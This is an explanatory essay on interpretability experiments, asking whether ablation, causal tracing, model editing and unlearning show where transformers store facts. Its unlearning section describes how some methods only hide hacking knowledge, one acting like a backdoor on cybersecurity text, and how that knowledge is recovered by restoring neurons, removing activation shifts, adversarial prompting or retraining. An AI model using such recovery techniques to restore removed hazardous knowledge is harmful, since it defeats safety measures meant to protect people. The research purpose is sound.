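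## Can removing parts show where a fact is stored?

Attention weights and MLP weights can both hold facts, so we can't tell from their capacity which of them hold the capital of France in a real model. An obvious experiment is to remove part of the model and see whether it still answers "Paris". Goodfire found that predictions survive the loss of most MLP neurons, but this doesn't by itself show that the model's knowledge is either in the few that remain or outside the MLP layers.

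Neither conclusion follows. The neurons that remain change from token to token and are always the ones firing most strongly, so the MLP layers still produce most of their usual output.

The same reasoning would also rule out the attention layers. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) ranked the attention heads of OPT-66B by importance for each task and removed the least important first, a tenth of the total at a time. Average accuracy changed little until about 70 percent of the heads were gone. If removing most of a layer's parts with little effect showed that its knowledge was stored elsewhere, that knowledge would be in neither the MLP layers nor the attention layers, which leaves little except the token vectors.

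### How many neurons a whole text uses

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and keeps 8 percent of them, about 328, on each token. If the choices were independent, the chance that a given neuron is never kept in n tokens would be 0.92ⁿ.

| Tokens | Neurons kept at least once | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 8% |
| 10 | 2,317 | 57% |
| 100 | 4,095 | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 100% |

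Only about two neurons would be kept on all of the first three tokens, and probably none on all of the first four. So a model could need just 8 percent of its neurons for any one token and still need all of them within a page of text. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) makes this point with measurements of ReLU models, in which different inputs together activate all the neurons, though some fire far more often than others.

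The sets of neurons active on different tokens overlap more than they would if each set were chosen independently. Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and a language, and some neurons respond to things that are common in any text. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found that in layers where about 7 percent of neurons fire on each token, about 30 percent of a token's active neurons had also been active on the token before. Independent choices would give about 7 percent. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) likewise found that the share of neurons not yet used falls more slowly over a text than the formula predicts.

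The sets of neurons that different tokens activate can overlap heavily. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that 4.1 percent of the neurons in a model's first layer were active on an average token, 12.2 percent at some point in a sequence of 512 tokens, and only 13.3 percent at some point in a batch of 8,192. Deleting most of that layer's neurons would probably have no effect on predictions for similar text. The number of neurons needed per token therefore doesn't determine how many the model needs overall, so researchers also have to measure the overlap in each layer, on varied text.

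### Four reasons why a missing part can matter

If removing a part does stop a model from answering "Paris", that part may have stored the fact. But it may instead have moved the fact, as a head does when it copies "Paris" from one position to another, or controlled whether the model expresses it, for example by suppressing competing words. It may also have supplied values that later layers depend on, such as the very large, nearly constant ones that some MLP layers write at certain tokens.

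| Role of the part | What changes when it is removed | What brings "Paris" back |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the fact | "Paris" fails in every wording, along with any other facts stored there | Teaching the model the fact again |
| Transports it | All answers that take the same route fail | Supplying the missing vector, or rebuilding the route |
| Controls its expression | "Paris" becomes less likely, or more likely | Reversing the change in control |
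| Supplies a background | Nearly everything fails, including 2 + 2 | Putting a suitable constant in its place |

These predictions assume that the part has only one role and that nothing makes up for its absence.

Per-token ablation can't distinguish the four roles. A neuron that stores, passes on or suppresses an answer will usually fire strongly when it does so, and the background values are among the largest activations. The experiment keeps strong activations, so the model's answer should stay the same in all four cases.

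Removing a part is more informative if the experimenter tries several replacement values for its activations. If setting them to zero (zero ablation) ruins the answer but setting them to their average (mean ablation) doesn't, the part was probably supplying something common to all the prompts. If the experimenter inserts the part's activations from a prompt about Peru and the model answers "Lima", the part carries information about the country, but it could be either storing that information or passing it along from another part.

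The last MLP layer of GPT-2 small is probably an example of control. Balogh argues that attention has already added a strong set of candidate next tokens to the residual stream, so this layer determines whether the current prediction needs correcting. That would explain why switching off neurons there made correct answers more likely.

### How compensation hides a necessary part

A part can supply most of an answer and still look unimportant, because later layers often make up for what is missing. Suppose part A adds 3 to the lead of "Paris" over its closest rival. Part B adds 1, or 3 when A is missing. Compare this with a chain, in which A looks up the answer and B copies it to the last position:

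| Removed | Lead of "Paris" with a backup | Lead with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When one part can back up the other, removing either one alone causes a loss of only 1 point, although together they supply all 4. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that the fact was stored mostly elsewhere. Removing both at once reveals the backup, because the joint loss is greater than the sum of the two separate losses. When the parts form a chain, the joint loss is smaller than that sum.

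Removing a single neuron can also have little effect, because several neurons may carry the same fact. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work on these "degenerate" knowledge neurons. In the paper's experiments, ranking neurons by correlation and directly intervening on them identified the same neuron in only one of five models.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares the effects of removing MLP layers, attention layers or both from several neighbouring layers at a time. The resulting factual signal was 9.6 for MLP layers, 3.9 for attention layers and 8.4 for both. If the two were backups for each other, the joint figure should have been larger than the sum of the separate ones. It looks more like one depends on the other, though the joint figure would also stop rising if the measure was already near its maximum. The paper also treats the first eight layers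 as mainly refining the meaning of tokens in context, which is debatable because nearly all the candidate entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first six.

### A good place to edit may not be where the fact was

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, the layers that causal tracing identified as most important were also layers where ROME could change a fact by editing the weights. The two results appear to confirm each other, so editing might seem to avoid the problems described above.

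Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

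Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2 to 90 percent scores 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

Facts were generally no easier to change at the layers where tracing located them. In GPT-J, the correlation between the editing score and the tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in the usual range of layers 4 to 9 still worked on them.

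ROME's high scores can't fully explain why tracing accounted for so little in these figures. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to work on the same noisy version of the subject that tracing uses.

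Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

They still think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but not necessarily where to intervene to change it. If they are right, a successful edit adds no evidence for the location that tracing suggests. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They edited only MLP weights, so the experiments don't compare MLP layers with attention as places to store a new fact.

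Later results differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing and editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. These correlations compare whole layers, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict the finding about individual facts in GPT-J.

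Tracing may not even give a consistent location for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower using several prompts, and the trace peaked at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find" and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a handful of examples, but rewording a prompt changes how the model recalls a fact and can't change where the fact is stored in the weights.

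*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 paper, adapts methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location, so that a location isn't judged by a poorly chosen edit. It gives a case where the evidence from edits looks strong but the proposed localisation clearly fails. To support a localisation claim, researchers therefore need to compare the best edit at the proposed location with the best edits elsewhere.

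### Models that only seem to forget

Developers also try to remove knowledge through further training, which is called unlearning. For example, they may try to remove a model's knowledge of hacking while keeping everything else. Shone and Dunlap think most of these methods only hide knowledge, a view they based partly on testing each model in two ways.

Both tests used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

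The methods hid answers in two main ways. Some worked like a backdoor that disrupted the model's internal computation when the text was about cybersecurity. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to belong to this group. Other methods let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. They suppressed it partly by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, often by a factor of 3 to 50.

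In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and the models again ranked some of the suppressed answers first. Those neurons controlled whether the answers appeared, but the answers were stored elsewhere. Someone who found these neurons without knowing the model's history could easily have called them knowledge neurons.

The nine models that failed the probability test haven't necessarily lost the knowledge either. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's activations in a single direction on cybersecurity questions. The right answer came first on 32 to 47 percent of these questions with the shift in place, and on 72 to 84 percent after the researchers removed it.

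Suppressing an answer seems to be easier than disabling the neurons that normally produce it. In the companion study, also according to 凤凰网, researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After they intervened on the neurons that helped the model attribute *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The model had apparently kept part of the information and filled in the rest. This doesn't prove that the neurons stored the missing part, since they could have been passing it on.

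Prompts alone can sometimes recover a fact that a model seems to have forgotten. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then applied six unlearning methods. A second model wrote and refined prompts to draw out the forgotten answers. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that this worked in up to 84.3 percent of tests. The second model couldn't have supplied the answers because it had never trained on the invented facts. If the grading was right, the unlearned model's weights must still have held them. However, the grader was another language model, and it is unclear whether facts learned in a short burst of training are easier to hide or to erase.

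Further training can also restore erased knowledge, even when the new training data is unrelated to it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies networks trained on logical clauses, with weights that researchers can read directly. Training on unrelated clauses could restore a clause that had been erased. Erasure had often left the weights close to their old values. The paper finds that the weights moved consistently along the line of the original erasure during the later training, which is evidence against the possibility that small random changes restored the clause.

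*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that splits MLP weight vectors into interpretable features and removes the ones associated with a concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7 percent, and the erasure was up to 38 percent more robust than with leading alternatives. Damage that is harder to undo is better evidence of storage than a low score alone, so this result supports storage in the MLP layers. It doesn't rule out storage elsewhere, because the method changes only MLP weights and a similar method for attention weights might work equally well.

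### A test that could separate storage from transport

A more decisive experiment would test whether the pruned model can recall facts, instead of measuring its average loss. The model would write out its answers to several wordings of each question, because it may still have a fact but fail to choose the right multiple-choice letter or to handle one phrasing. It would also answer questions whose answers are in the prompt. If it fails at those too, the damage isn't specific to stored facts.

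A fair comparison between attention and MLP layers removes the same number of parameters from each. Jin and colleagues came close when they pruned each kind of layer separately in LLaMA-13B, but they removed equal percentages of the weights. The MLP layers have about twice as many weights, so a fair match for removing 60 percent of the attention weights would have been removing 30 percent of the MLP weights. Shaaban and Elmahallawy matched the number of neurons when they tested whether models could still identify names, but an MLP neuron has more parameters than an attention neuron.

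Removing equal amounts from attention and MLP layers still wouldn't be a fair comparison, because deleting query and key weights changes which tokens the heads draw information from. That would impair recall even if the heads stored no facts. An experimenter can avoid this by recording the attention pattern in the intact model and holding it fixed while removing value and output weights. Token vectors may also hold facts, so they need a separate test. Pochinkov and Schoots, for example, left them unchanged when they pruned attention and MLP neurons.

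Removing the same number of parts at random shows how much damage to expect from any removal of that size. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) has a good design for this, although it studies reasoning rather than facts. For each number of attention heads removed, it repeats the random choice five times and reports the average with a 95 percent confidence interval. A study of facts should also take the random parts from the same layers as the chosen ones, because damage to early layers spreads further.

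Random controls are useful only alongside a test of general ability. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads from GPT-2 XL at random, the model recited fewer memorised passages than after targeted removal. This isn't evidence that the random heads stored the memories, because random removal damaged much more than recall. In a similar comparison, where the targeted heads were chosen for a test of predicting a passage's last word, random removal cut accuracy on that test from 61 to 20 percent.

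The last step is to try to recover the facts, as Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did in a 2024 experiment. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 percent of its original level, so retraining had evidently restored access to facts that were still in the weights.

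Researchers could use the same procedure after deleting weights. Suppose a model recalls 90 percent of the 2,000 invented facts it was trained on. Deleting some of its MLP weights reduces recall to 20 percent, and so does deleting the same number of attention weights instead. The researchers then retrain each damaged model on 1,000 of the facts and test it on the other 1,000. If recall of those rises to 80 percent in the model with damaged attention but stays near 20 percent in the model with damaged MLPs, the deleted MLP weights stored most of the lost facts, while the deleted attention weights mainly gave access to facts stored elsewhere. The opposite result would point to storage in attention.

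A control model that never learned the second 1,000 facts should go through the same retraining, to show how many answers a model can get right by guessing. The recovery must also be selective. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this in toy networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions. Restoring a saved bias made some networks detect a suppressed feature again. Taking the absolute value of the feature's score also raised the output, but even when the feature was absent. In a language model, the fact that Paris is the capital of France has been recovered only if the model outputs "Paris" for France and still outputs "Lima" for Peru.

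If the MLP and attention layers each hold a copy of a fact, the model may still recall it after either kind is removed, so the experiment would also have to test removing both. Where a fact is stored may also depend on which layers the model had during training. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) finds that in a small two-layer transformer, the MLP layers store a generic association between words, but in a version without MLP layers, the attention value matrix stores it instead.

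A full test would remove equal numbers of attention and MLP weights, compare the effect on factual recall with that of random removals, and then try to recover what was lost. None of these studies does all three. Jin and colleagues come closest on removal, and Deeb and Roger come closest on recovery.
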